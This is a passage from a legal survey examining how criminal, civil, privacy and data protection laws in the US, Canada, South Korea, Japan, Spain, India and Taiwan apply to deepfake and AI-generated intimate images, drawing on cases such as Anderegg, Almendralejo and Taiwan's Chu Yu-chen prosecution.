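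The Eighth Circuit accepted the argument from *Stevens* in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), which Justia summarises. A man had put his eleven-year-old half-sister's face on an image of a woman having sex and sent the picture to the girl's Facebook page. The court treated the image as protected speech but upheld the ban because the government had a compelling interest in protecting the girl and no less restrictive way to do so than forbidding him to distribute the image.

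That reasoning works well for distribution but less well for a fake that never leaves its maker's phone, because a picture nobody else has seen cannot yet have damaged the child's reputation. New Hampshire's Supreme Court reached that conclusion in *State v. Zidel* (2008) and overturned a man's convictions for possessing pictures of girls' faces on naked adult bodies. Even the Fifth Circuit left open whether people have a right to keep such material privately at home, because Mecham had not claimed one.

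States can avoid some of this trouble with careful wording. In *Brasse v. State* (2025), the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland upheld a statute that covers computer-generated images only if they are indistinguishable from "an actual and identifiable child". The court read those words to include morphed images and deepfakes, and held that the First Amendment does not protect either when a real child's face is used. The defendant's own videos showed real abuse, but the court had to decide what the statute covered because he had challenged all of it as too broad.

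### Obscenity and the privacy of the home

Obscenity law does not depend on the age of the person depicted, so it could in principle cover synthetic intimate images of adults, which child abuse law does not. The US test comes from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

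That test takes no account of the person depicted, including whether she consented. Nudity alone is not obscene, so the law does not cover most nudified photographs of adults. A face-swapped pornographic video could be obscene, but usually only if the original was too, and American prosecutors rarely charge anyone over ordinary adult pornography. In Canada, one of the guilty pleas in the Halifax case was to an obscenity offence, but because it was a plea, nobody argued over whether the pictures were obscene.

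The Supreme Court also held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. An American who makes an obscene fake of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer therefore cannot be charged with possessing obscenity.

Prosecutors are now testing how far *Stanley* extends. After *Free Speech Coalition*, Congress passed section 1466A of Title 18, which bans obscene depictions of minors in sexual conduct whether or not the minor exists. In 2024 a grand jury indicted Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, under that section. The government alleges that he used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. He faced charges of production, distribution, transfer to a minor and possession, and the trial judge dismissed the possession charge.

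On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit affirmed that dismissal, in an opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government had tried to distinguish *Stanley* on the grounds that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* concerned only pornography with adults, but the judges read it as a decision about the home, whatever the material showed.

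That left *Osborne*, under which a state can punish possession at home when the material shows real children. The government had conceded that Anderegg's pictures did not. It argued that such images still endanger real children, because abusers can use them for grooming and because they normalise abuse and sustain the market. It also argued that prosecutors can no longer easily prove that a real picture is real. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. The Seventh Circuit admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a decision from that era to current image generators, but held that only the Supreme Court could change it. Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Justices for guidance.

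The other three charges against Anderegg remain, so the government can still try him for making the pictures even though it may not punish him for keeping them. The Seventh Circuit did not have to address this oddity, since only the possession charge was before it. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, decided in October 2025, the Eighth Circuit had upheld a conviction under the same statute for *receiving* obscene anime images, on the ground that obscenity is unprotected whether the children are real or fictional. The two results are compatible, because *Stanley* has never given anyone a right to acquire obscene material through commerce. But a person with an image generator does not need to acquire it from anyone. If courts extend *Stanley* to production at home, prosecutors will be unable to use much of section 1466A against people who never share their images.

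Anderegg's images were not synthetic intimate images, because they showed no identifiable person. The ruling probably does not help someone who nudifies a photo of a real child. He would face a charge under section 2256(8)(C), and prosecutors could use the argument from *Osborne* about injury to a real child. The law differs in the Eighth Circuit, which treats the morphed image itself as protected speech and has so far upheld only a ban on distributing it.

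Canada also punishes possession of wholly invented images. In Alberta, police seized 4,088 images, almost all computer-generated, and the owner pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography, according to NCPAC's *R v Hijazi* (2025). In *R v Sharpe* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court made an exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for private use. Larouche might have tried to rely on this exception for his deepfakes, but he pleaded guilty, and an image built from photographs of abused children would have been a poor test case.

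### Files and objects in South Korea and Japan

South Korea's Criminal Act punishes people who make or distribute obscene documents, drawings, films and other "objects". Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court* reported in January 2024 that a prosecution had failed because of the word "objects". Between April and November 2017, a student named Lee used social media to commission 17 composite nudes of women he knew from someone he never identified. A person who found Lee's lost phone saw the pictures while looking for its owner and passed them to the victims, who went to the police that December.

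Lee had joined the army by then, so military courts heard the case. Two of them found him guilty of inducing the manufacture of obscene objects, among other charges, and sentenced him to eight months in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the judgment. It had already held that a computer file is not an obscene object under the article on distribution, and it read the neighbouring article on manufacture the same way. On that reading, the 17 pictures might have supported a conviction if the maker had printed them and mailed them to Lee.

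The article on synthetic imagery that South Korea added in 2020 could not apply to Lee, because he had ordered the pictures three years earlier. It might not have covered him anyway, because it originally punished only people who made such images in order to distribute them. The legislature did not remove that condition until 2024.

The Court also excluded the evidence for a separate charge, that Lee had secretly filmed women and girls on the subway and in classrooms. The victims had handed over the phone as proof of the composites. The Court held that police should have stopped and obtained a new warrant when they came across the other pictures, and that a warrant military prosecutors got nine months later did not make the evidence admissible.

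Japan's obscenity article had similar wording until parliament amended it in 2011 to cover electronic records and their transmission. The article was still hard to apply to fakes. When Tokyo police arrested two men in 2020 over face-swapped pornography of celebrities, they used defamation and copyright law. Japanese obscenity cases usually depend on whether genitals are visible, and commercial pornography there blurs them, so a face swap into a legally sold video was probably no more obscene than the original. But in October 2025 Tokyo police arrested a man under the obscenity article over sexual AI images resembling actresses and other famous women.

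### When the fake shows a child but the court sees none

In 2026 a South Korean court refused to treat composites of young celebrities as child abuse material. Herald Business reports that a man in his twenties had paid 20,000 won, about $13, for pictures that put the faces of female idol singers on other women's naked bodies. Prosecutors said the singers were under age and charged him with possessing child sexual exploitation material, which carries a minimum of one year in prison.

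The Cheonan branch of the Daejeon District Court acquitted him, giving three reasons of very different weight. One concerned whether the buyer could recognise that a singer was under 19, which the court said is not common knowledge just because she is in an idol group. Another was that the composites were so poor that anyone could tell they were fake. Neither reason would stop the law from applying to a convincing fake of a girl whose age is obvious.

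The court's remaining reason was that no actual child victim appeared directly in the pictures, which were "nothing more than fabricated images". That description fits every synthetic intimate image of a child. The reason also fits poorly with the statute, whose definition extends to representations that people would clearly recognise as children. If other courts adopt it, Korean prosecutors will have to rely on the dedicated deepfake statute for children as well as adults. South Korea made possession of such fakes a crime only in 2024, so prosecutors may have no charge to bring for anything a person bought and kept before then.

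### Classmates as offenders

Spain's best-known case shows child abuse law at its most effective, but also how awkwardly it fits the people now making these images. In September 2023, families in Almendralejo, a town in Extremadura, discovered that boys had used a nudify tool on social media pictures of more than twenty local girls, some as young as 11, and shared the results in WhatsApp groups. Spain had no offence that named deepfakes, but since 2015 its Criminal Code had defined child pornography to include realistic images of a minor's sexual organs, so prosecutors did not need a real nude photograph.

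In 2024 the juvenile court in Badajoz convicted 15 minors of 20 counts of creating child abuse images and 20 counts of offences against moral integrity. It gave each of them a year's probation and ordered classes on equality and on the responsible use of technology. Some of the boys involved were under 14, the age of criminal responsibility in Spain.

The moral integrity charge punishes degrading treatment regardless of the victim's age, so it might have been available if the victims had been adults. It also describes what happened to the girls better than the child abuse images charge does. Laws on child abuse images were written mainly for adults with a sexual interest in children, and their penalties reflect that. Barrett gives a range of 5 to 40 years in prison for federal convictions in the United States. Spain could impose probation because its juvenile system sets its own sentences,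 whatever the offence.

Cases with teenage suspects are now common. South Korean police arrested 3,557 people in a yearlong crackdown on online sexual crime, in which deepfakes were the largest category, and nearly half the suspects were teenagers. If the only available charge was written for adult abusers, a prosecutor must either use it against a fourteen-year-old or bring no case.

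## Publicity rights, privacy claims and defamation

A woman or girl depicted in a fake nude can sue the person who made it even if the police tell her that no crime was committed or prosecutors decide not to bring charges. American law gives her several older claims that do not depend on a dedicated statute, but each can fail on at least one element if the fake was made for amusement.

### The right of publicity

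The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. In the United States it comes from state law, and its scope varies by state. Under California's Civil Code section 3344, the claimant must prove that the defendant knowingly used her name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without her consent, either on or in products or to advertise or sell something.

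A fake picture can support a claim if someone looking at it with the naked eye can reasonably tell whom it shows, and a good face swap easily passes that test. A successful claimant receives the greater of $750 or her actual losses, plus the defendant's profits from the use. She has to prove only his gross revenue, and he must then prove his expenses. If the court orders him to take the image down, he normally has two business days to do so. The winner also recovers legal fees, so a victim who loses may have to pay the defendant's.

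Section 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, *Action for injunction and for damages*, lets people sue anyone who uses their picture or likeness in the state "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of trade" without written consent. Section 50, *Right of privacy*, makes the same use a misdemeanor. Since 1903, New York has therefore had a criminal law that could cover some synthetic intimate images, although prosecutions under it seem to be very rare.

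The lawyers Rosenthal and Werbin recount that public outcry over the flour company case led to these sections, and the legislators addressed only the wrong in that case, an advertisement. New York courts have not filled the gap this left, and the Digital Media Law Project's *New York Right of Publicity Law* confirms that the state has no separate common-law right of publicity.

The state's courts read "advertising" fairly broadly, though the defendant must still be promoting something. In *Beverley v. Women's Med. Ctr* (1991), a clinic had printed a doctor's name, photograph and title in a calendar that also praised its services. The court held that this was advertising because the praise was meant to keep existing patients and attract new ones.

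California also recognizes a common-law claim, which may be broader than the one under section 3344. The legal research service Alexi quotes a 2013 California decision, *Ross v. Roberts*, which requires the defendant to have used the claimant's identity to his own advantage, "commercially or otherwise".

### An actress, a YouTuber and a schoolgirl

An actress whose face appears on a subscription site for fake pornography has the strongest publicity claim. The site sells videos containing her likeness and uses her name to attract customers, which satisfies the wording of both California's and New York's laws. The operator would probably argue that the First Amendment protects the videos as creative works. California's courts do protect artists who transform a celebrity's likeness into something new, but a face swap is worth money only if it looks exactly like her. She is likely to have more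 difficulty finding the operator than answering this defence.

Gibi, a popular YouTuber, was one of many women whom one man had put into fake pornography, according to Context, a news service of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. In early 2024 she was preparing to sue him. Her face has commercial value, but liability under section 3344 depends on how the maker used it. If such a man posts the videos for free, he has sold nothing. The website may earn money from advertisements beside them, but under section 3344 a use does not require consent solely because the material contains paid advertising, so a court must decide whether the use was directly connected with the advertising. Under the common-law claim, she could argue that he gained attention or sexual gratification, and that this was an advantage "otherwise" than commercial.

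The schoolgirl has the weakest claim of the three. Boys like those described in *Boys are taking images of female classmates* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2024) have no product to sell when they pass a picture around, so neither section 3344 nor the New York law would normally apply, however many pupils saw it. The $750 minimum could help people whose faces have no market value, but she cannot claim it without a commercial use. She could try the common-law claim in California, but she had nothing comparable in New York until November 2020, when the governor signed a law that also dealt with sexually explicit depictions (Right of Publicity Roadmap, *New York*). The Westfield pupil sued under the federal intimate-image statute instead.

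The commercial requirement makes sense for a right that protects people from being used in advertising without pay. For synthetic intimate images it is perverse, because a victim can lose her claim on the ground that the man who humiliated her did it for fun rather than for money.

### The Arizona lawsuit

Ordinary women can have a strong publicity claim if someone sells their likenesses. On 22 January 2026 three women sued the alleged operators of such a business in an Arizona court. Perez Hesano and Brand's *Complaint and Petition for Damages* (2026) alleges that three men and their businesses, CreatorCore and AI ModelForge, took clothed photographs from women's social media accounts and used them to build "AI influencers", each a consistent copy of a real woman that a customer could pose in any way. It also alleges that customers paid more for a subscription that could produce nudes, and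 that the businesses taught them how to sell the results on subscription pornography sites.

One plaintiff, M.G., was a personal assistant in her twenties who waited tables at weekends. Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) quotes her saying she had never wanted to become popular on social media. The complaint alleges that her picture appeared on CreatorCore's homepage and that another plaintiff was on sale as a ready-made model. If the women can prove this, the defendants used their likenesses both in a product and to advertise it. The women ask for the market value of each use and all the revenue from it. They also allege that the men gave up $150,000 held by a payment company rather than remove the nude feature, which, if true, is strong evidence that customers were paying for that feature.

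Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026) suggests that the case could be an early test of whether "revenge porn" laws can cover AI imagery. Arizona's intimate-image offence now includes realistic fakes, but the person who discloses the image must intend to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the woman in it. A man who wants subscribers can say he intended none of these things, though the women argue that he knew he would cause them emotional and financial harm. The publicity claim may be easier to prove because it does not depend on his feelings about the women, and his wish to make money helps to prove it.

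The complaint also includes claims for unjust enrichment and conversion, which means wrongfully taking or using someone's property. Conversion is the more doubtful claim because courts developed it for tangible things, and the women still have their faces and photographs.

### Privacy, reputation and distress

The American claim for public disclosure of private facts covers stolen nude pictures but not fabricated ones, because the matter disclosed must be true. The claimant must also show that the defendant widely publicised a private matter, that this would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and that the public had no legitimate interest in it. A fake discloses no fact about the woman's body, so she defeats her own claim by saying that the picture does not show her.

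English judges avoided this problem in their equivalent claim, misuse of private information. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) the Court of Appeal held that the question is whether the information is private, not whether it is true. An English victim can therefore argue that a picture of her having sex is private information even though the event never happened.

American law deals with offensive falsehoods through a separate claim called false light. The defendant must have given the public a false impression of the claimant that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and must have known it was false or been reckless about it. A convincing fake fits these elements well. An Ontario court recognised the same claim in 2019, in a case involving a man who had accused a woman and her family of drugging and kidnapping children (Szemok-Uto, *We Are Not Ready for Deepfakes*, 2023). But several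 American states reject false light, including New York and, since 2008, Florida. Where the claim exists, the defendant must usually have reached the public at large, so sharing a picture in a group chat of eight friends would not be enough.

A defamation claim can rest on a statement made to just one other person. The claimant must show a false statement of fact about her that damages her reputation, and a degree of fault. A private person usually has to prove only carelessness. A public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth, which is easy to show against the person who made the fake but harder against someone who reposted it.

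A picture can be a statement of fact if viewers believe it. In 1995, the House of Lords decided a case about fake pictures, *Charleston v News Group Newspapers*. The *News of the World* had printed images from a computer game that showed the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of people apparently having sex. The article said that the actors had known nothing about it. The actors argued that many readers look only at headlines and pictures. The judges held that an ordinary reader would have read enough of the article to learn that the pictures were fake, so the newspaper had not defamed the actors.

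A maker who labels a picture "AI fake" can use the same argument. Many celebrity videos hardly need the label, since they appear on sites that openly advertise deepfakes. The label does little for the victim, who still has to live with strangers watching the video. If someone reposts the file without the label, she may have a good claim against that person but a poor one against the maker.

A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress has the advantage that nobody needs to believe the picture is real. The defendant must have intentionally or recklessly caused severe distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. A defendant who hid the picture from the woman it depicts can deny that he meant to distress her, so she has to argue that he recklessly ignored the risk that she would find out.

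Famous claimants face another obstacle. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), *Hustler* had printed a mock advertisement, labelled in small print as a parody, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken sex with his mother. The jury found that nobody would take it as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that a public figure must show a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly. A judge might decide that a pornographic fake of an actress has nothing to do with satire or public debate, but a defendant who had labelled it as fake would have a serious argument that *Falwell* protected it.

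| Claim | Fake that viewers believe | Fake with a clear "AI" label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right of publicity | Depends on commercial use | Depends on commercial use |
| Private facts (US) | Fails, because the picture is false | Fails |
| False light | Possible, if the state allows it and the public saw the image | Doubtful |
| Defamation | Strong | Weak |
| Emotional distress | Possible, if the distress is severe | Possible for a private person, doubtful for a public figure |

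Copyright can sometimes help because making a fake requires copying a photograph. Whoever took the photograph usually owns the copyright, and that may be a friend rather than the woman pictured. Szemok-Uto notes that Canadian law allows up to $20,000 for each work in commercial cases, but only $100 to $5,000 in others. The law also has exceptions for private use and for non-commercial content made from existing works, and Szemok-Uto expects the exception for non-commercial content to defeat most victims' claims. That may be too pessimistic, since this exception requires people to mention the source where reasonable, and makers of fakes seldom do.

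### Megan Thee Stallion's verdict

In December 2025 a Miami jury found the blogger Milagro Cooper, known online as Milagro Gramz, liable to the rapper Megan Pete, who performs as Megan Thee Stallion. According to Pete's complaint, Cooper had urged her followers to watch a sexual deepfake of Pete on X. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Verdict Form* (2025) shows that the defamation count concerned statements implying that Pete had lied under oath at the criminal trial of the rapper Tory Lanez, who is serving ten years in prison for shooting her. Many headlines, including Local 10's *Miami jury finds Milagro Gramz liable for defaming Megan Thee Stallion* (2025), presented the verdict as a defamation victory, but that count did not concern the video.

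The jury considered Cooper's conduct over the video under two other counts, intentional infliction of emotional distress and promotion of an altered sexual depiction. The second was based on a new Florida law on manipulated images, according to CBS News' *Jurors rule in favor of Megan Thee Stallion*.

The jury awarded $75,000 in all. ABA Journal's *If you can't shake it off, demand it be taken off* reports that $50,000 of this was for promoting the altered depiction. Another $16,000 was for defamation, which leaves $9,000 for emotional distress. Emotional distress was the only older claim that could cover the video, and it brought in less than a fifth of what the dedicated statute did. The comparison is imperfect, because jurors who had already compensated Pete for the video under one count may not have wanted to pay her twice.

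Pete had testified that the video cost her at least four contracts worth about $1 million each. She told the court, "Though I know it was not me", according to the Miami Herald, but her distress count still succeeded. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes Florida's standard for that claim as high but surmountable.

Pete nearly lost the defamation award because she had not given Cooper written notice before suing, which Florida requires when the defendant is a media defendant. The jurors found that Cooper was not neutral or impartial but should still count as a media defendant, and the judge cut the damages to $59,000. On 29 May 2026 the judge restored the full amount. Urban Mag's *Judge Reinstates Defamation Claim, $75,000 Award for Megan Thee Stallion* explains that Cooper had taken payments from people connected to Lanez and had helped with his defence.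 Other victims may face the same obstacle, because many people who spread fakes have a large following and can say that they publish news.

### Defamation as a crime in the Netherlands

Defamation is a crime in the Netherlands, so prosecutors could bring charges without the victim having to sue. Goudsmit Samaritter writes that before article 139h took effect in 2020, prosecutors charged people who had shared sexual images mainly with *smaad* (defamation) or *laster* (knowingly false defamation). Courts convicted people of *smaad* in 2017 and 2019, and a Rotterdam court convicted someone of the lesser offence of insult. In another 2017 case, a court treated a threat to publish nude photographs as a threat of written defamation. These cases concerned sexual image abuse generally and do not establish how the courts would have dealt with a fake.

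She objects that such charges treat appearing in a sexual image as shameful, because both offences require an attack on the victim's honour or good name. Dutch law has traditionally understood this as an accusation of something immoral or illegal, such as adultery or fraud, and having nude photographs of oneself is neither immoral nor illegal.

In one respect, *laster* fits a fake better than it fits a real photograph, because the maker knows that the scene never happened. But her objection still applies, since the prosecutor would have to argue that appearing in pornography dishonours a woman. One reply is that defamation law deals with how people actually react, and a teacher may lose her job over a fake whatever the judge thinks about nudity. That was a good reason to use the charge before 2020, when the alternative was often no charge at all, but it does not justify police advising victims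 of fakes to report defamation now that a better offence exists.

American law has the same awkward feature. The Arizona women describe the fakes as defamation involving "serious sexual misconduct", a category that traditionally does not require proof of financial loss. A victim therefore benefits from adopting a description of herself that she may find insulting.

### Orders against unknown people in India

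Courts in Delhi and Bombay have used celebrities' rights over their own identity, which Indian lawyers call personality rights, mainly to get material removed. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred named and unknown defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, face or voice, including through AI. The judge observed that morphed videos of Kapoor also demeaned the actresses shown with him. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh against tools that imitated his voice. In September 2025 the Delhi court granted an order to the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan, whose complaints included intimate AI images.

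The judges relied partly on the commercial value of a famous identity and partly on privacy and dignity. Privacy and dignity matter more for sexual fakes because they do not depend on anyone selling anything. Claimants can also proceed before they know who made an image, and the court can order internet companies to take down the pages that claimants list.

These orders are weaker precedents than they look. Judges usually make them at an early stage, often before any defendant has replied, so few of the arguments have been properly tested. The claimants are nearly always famous. A woman who was not famous won a removal order in Delhi in 2021 after someone copied her social media pictures to a pornographic site, but she relied on privacy, and the pictures were real. Sriram (2026), in *Deepfakes Consent and the Law*, points out that India has no statute specifically against deepfake pornography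 and that the makers are often abroad, where an Indian injunction has little practical effect.

### Finding the defendant and getting paid

American victims usually have to identify the maker before they can recover anything from him. An engineering student who uses the name Taylor Klein found half a dozen fake clips of herself online, posted with her real name, college and hometown. The police told her that nobody had broken the law. Context reports that she searched the forums herself and eventually traced the clips to a former friend, who had also targeted Gibi. Even with lawyers, the Arizona women name up to 50 "John Does" in their complaint, many of whom they know only by an Instagram or TikTok handle.

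A claimant can ask the court for a subpoena, which orders a website or internet provider to hand over account records. Aikey, writing in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, warns that the records may not identify the maker if they used public Wi-Fi or a foreign connection, and that the victim will have paid for the attempt either way.

A victim may also discover the picture too late to sue for defamation. Defamation claims expire after one year in New York and California, and the year normally starts when the defendant first publishes, even if she has not seen the picture. The Arizona women's lawyer told Axios that most victims find out only when someone they know has already seen it. The DEFIANCE bill, which the Senate passed again in January 2026, would allow ten years from discovery, but the House had not scheduled a vote when Aikey wrote that spring.

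Suing can also add to the harm, because American courts normally expect claimants to give their names, which permanently connects a woman with the image she wants people to forget. The Arizona women asked the judge to let them use initials. Rosen argues in *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence* that legislators should guarantee anonymous filing and set strict rules for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Discovery is a particular risk in a defamation case, because the claimant has to prove that the picture is false and the defendant may demand real intimate photographs or details of her sexual history.

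As Rosen notes, many victims mostly want the image gone, and these claims are poorly suited to that. American judges are traditionally reluctant to ban allegedly defamatory speech before trial. California's removal order is quick, but a victim can obtain one under section 3344 only if the use was commercial. Even if the maker obeys an order, the copies that strangers have saved remain.

Money is often the final obstacle to a claim. Lawyers may agree to work for a share of the damages, but only if they expect the defendant to be able to pay, and a schoolboy is unlikely to have savings. Insurance policies usually exclude deliberate harm. Even with a known defendant, experienced lawyers and a favourable jury, Pete won less than a third of the $240,000 that she said she had spent on a four-week therapy programme.

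## Data protection law

A victim in the European Union who cannot afford to sue can complain to a data protection regulator, which investigates at public expense. Legislators wrote data protection law mainly to regulate companies and government offices that keep files on people, but its wording is often broad enough to cover a man who collects photographs of women. The law does not require the image to be sexual or anyone to believe it is real.

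### Why a fake nude is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes a picture of a recognisable face. "Processing" covers almost anything someone can do with data, including collecting, altering and sharing it, and it needs a legal ground such as consent. A man who copies a photo of a woman's face from Instagram and uploads it to a nudify tool has therefore processed her personal data before the tool generates the nude image.

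The finished fake is personal data too. *Misuse of deepfakes in Spain* (2025), by the law firm ECIJA, explains that Spain's regulator treats an altered image as personal data if it allows someone to identify the person. The information does not have to be true. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, which would make little sense if it covered only accurate data. A data protection claim therefore does not fail because the image is false, as an American claim over private facts does. It also does not depend on whose body the picture shows, the question that troubled the Canadian judges.

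Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act, translated in TIPLO's *Personal Data Protection Act (2025-11-11 Amended)* (2026), lists "physical characteristics" among its examples of personal data. Much of it applies to any "non-government agency", which the Act defines to include individuals. Unlike the GDPR, the Act creates a criminal offence, punishable by up to five years in prison. Taiwanese prosecutors used it in one of the largest criminal cases over synthetic intimate images under existing law.

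### Chu Yu-chen's business

From July 2020 to October 2021, Chu Yu-chen, a YouTuber known as Xiaoyu, sold pornographic videos with the faces of 119 people, including politicians, entertainers and other YouTubers. According to the Taiwan High Court's appeal judgment on his sentence, *臺灣高等法院刑事判決 111年度上訴字第3787號*, his assistant, Chuang Hsin-juei, downloaded pictures and videos of the targets and extracted their faces. Chu then used the program DeepFaceLab to put the faces on performers in Japanese pornography.

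He advertised with 30-second clips on Twitter and YouTube and delivered the videos through Telegram groups. Members paid NT$800 (about US$27) for unlimited access to short videos, or NT$1,900 (about US$64) for ones lasting up to an hour. The two men took in NT$13.38 million (about US$447,000).

Police searched Chu's studio on 17 October 2021 and arrested him on suspicion of distributing obscene videos and public insult. Neither offence suited the facts well. Obscenity carried at most two years in prison and did not depend on whether the women had consented. A contributor to *請問利用換臉技術盜賣成人片，需要承擔哪些法律責任？* (2021), a question-and-answer page on the legal site Legis-pedia, doubted that public insult applied and thought defamation more likely, because public insult punishes mere abuse, whereas a realistic video conveys a factual claim that the celebrity appeared in pornography. The question posted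 on the page quoted a news report that prosecutors could only release Chu on bail of NT$300,000, because no law specifically governed this way of making money.

In March 2022 prosecutors charged both men with breaching the Personal Data Protection Act, aggravated defamation and selling obscene images. The men admitted the facts, and the New Taipei District Court convicted them that July on 119 counts, one for each victim. When one act breaks several criminal laws, Taiwanese courts sentence for the most serious offence. Aggravated defamation and obscenity each carried at most two years, less than the data protection offence, so that offence determined the sentence.

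The data protection offence also covered all 119 victims, because it does not require a complaint. Prosecutors can bring a defamation charge only if the victim makes one, and 36 had not.

### From a fine to prison

The district court gave Chu five months on each count and combined these into five years and six months. Taiwanese law allows offenders to pay instead of serving a term of six months or less for offences of this gravity, and the limit applies to each count separately. Chu could therefore pay NT$1,000 a day instead of serving any of the sentence, a total of NT$1.98 million, or about 15 percent of what the videos had earned.

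The Taipei Times reported public outrage. The victims' lawyers had asked for 12 years, but the court gave the men credit for confessing, apologising and trying to settle. Kao Chia-yu, a legislator whose face Chu had used, called the ruling too lenient and wanted the Act to allow harsher sentences. The court had imposed five months on each count, although the Act already allowed five years.

Prosecutors appealed only the sentences, and on 28 December 2023 the High Court agreed that they were too light. It also thought the district court was wrong to impose the same term whether or not a count included defamation, and it divided Chu's counts into two groups.

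| Ruling | Counts | Term for each | Combined term | Could Chu pay instead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| District court, July 2022 | All 119 | 5 months | 5 years 6 months | Yes |
| High Court, December 2023 | 83 that included defamation | 7 months | 5 years | No |
| High Court, December 2023 | 36 without defamation | 6 months | 1 year 8 months | Yes |

Two extra months on each of the 83 counts meant five years in prison instead of a fine. The judges reasoned that copies would circulate for years and that later viewers might not know they were fake. Seventeen victims had signed settlements with the men, but the men had paid none of the money. Chuang, as the employee, was sentenced to four years and six months, but he could still pay a fine instead.

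Both sides appealed again. Prosecutors wanted Chuang to receive the same terms as Chu. Chu argued that the aggravated defamation offence covers writing and drawings, and that counting computer files as writing extended a criminal statute by analogy. A similar argument had succeeded in South Korea over the word "objects" in the obscenity law. On 8 May 2024 the Taiwan Supreme Court dismissed both appeals in *最高法院刑事判決 113年度台上字第1728號* and left the five years in place. It did not decide whether files count as writing, because a defamation charge could not go to the Supreme Court on its own and Chu's objections to the data protection sentence were not valid grounds of appeal.

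Chu was therefore convicted of the data protection offence, but he had to go to prison because of the defamation, on an interpretation of the law that Taiwan's highest court never examined in his case.

### The elements, and why the money mattered

Article 41 of the Act requires a breach of its rules on collecting or using personal data, harm to another person, and intent either to obtain an unlawful benefit or to harm someone else's interests.

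Chu breached Article 20, which lets private persons use data only as far as necessary for the specific purpose for which they collected it, with exceptions such as consent. The High Court held that putting the women's faces into pornography plainly went beyond that. This reasoning is a little weak, because Chu had collected the pictures to make pornography. Article 19, which requires a lawful ground for collecting data, would be a sounder basis. It allows people to gather data from public sources, but not if the person concerned has an overriding interest in preventing it. Breaching either article is enough for a conviction under Article 41, and since Chu admitted the charges, no court had to choose between them.

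The defendant's intent was easy to prove because he had a price list and the fees went into his own bank account. Taiwan's Supreme Court had ruled in 2020, in an unrelated case, that the "unlawful benefit" must be financial, although the harm need not be. Someone who makes a fake to amuse his friends seeks no financial benefit, so a prosecutor has to show that he meant to harm the woman depicted.

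Article 41 of Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act can apply without any sale. In *臺灣新北地方法院刑事簡易判決 114年度簡字第107號* (2025), the New Taipei District Court convicted a man who had used AI to make three sexual images of a woman and shared them in 2023, finding that he intended to harm her interests. Taiwan had a dedicated statute by then, but the court still recorded the convictions under Article 41. It sentenced him to four months in prison, which he could convert to a fine. He had confessed, and the charge would have been harder to prove against a man who insisted that he had only been joking.

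The court also confiscated the full NT$13.38 million in profits, attributing about NT$12.08 million to Chu and NT$1.3 million to Chuang.

### What the victims received

Under the Act, a victim who cannot prove the size of her loss can normally ask for only NT$500 to NT$20,000 in compensation per incident. The judges in the victims' lawsuits instead based their awards on the Civil Code, mainly its protection of reputation.

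In January 2023 the New Taipei District Court's *臺灣新北地方法院民事判決 111年度訴字第2501號* awarded NT$600,000 to a student who also worked as a model and had claimed NT$1 million over six videos. The same court's *臺灣新北地方法院民事判決 111年度重訴字第561號* awarded five other victims NT$500,000 each. In December 2024 the Taiwan High Court's *臺灣高等法院民事判決 113年度重訴字第12號* awarded six streamers and YouTubers between NT$200,000 and NT$500,000 each, depending partly on how many videos Chu had made of them. They had asked for NT$5 million each. The two men told the court they could not pay.

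Chu's defence to the student's claim was that his subscribers knew the videos were fake. The court agreed, since the name of his Twitter account made this clear, and accepted that showing them the videos had not damaged her reputation. It still held him liable because people copy online videos, strangers who came across a copy would think it was real, and he must have known this as someone in the business. The House of Lords had protected the *News of the World* because an ordinary reader would have read the article under the pictures. The Taiwanese judge considered how people would understand a video without its explanation, which is more realistic for files that anyone can save and repost.

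### Regulators in Spain and Italy

Spain's data protection agency opened an investigation in September 2023 into the fake nudes of schoolgirls in Almendralejo. In November 2025 it announced that it had fined one person €2,000 for distributing manipulated pictures containing real faces. According to Fine Day Radio's *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors*, the agency cut the fine to €1,200 because the person admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images in landmark sanction* (2025) describes the families' reaction as mixed and notes that the fine was separate from the criminal case against the boys.

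The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million, so the agency could have imposed a far larger one. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, and the GDPR's upper limits suit multinational companies better than a private individual in a small town. Still, Chu's subscription income would have covered a €1,200 fine within a day or two. Taiwan's ordinary penalties for unlawful use are also modest, at NT$50,000 to NT$500,000, though the regulator can impose them repeatedly until the breach stops.

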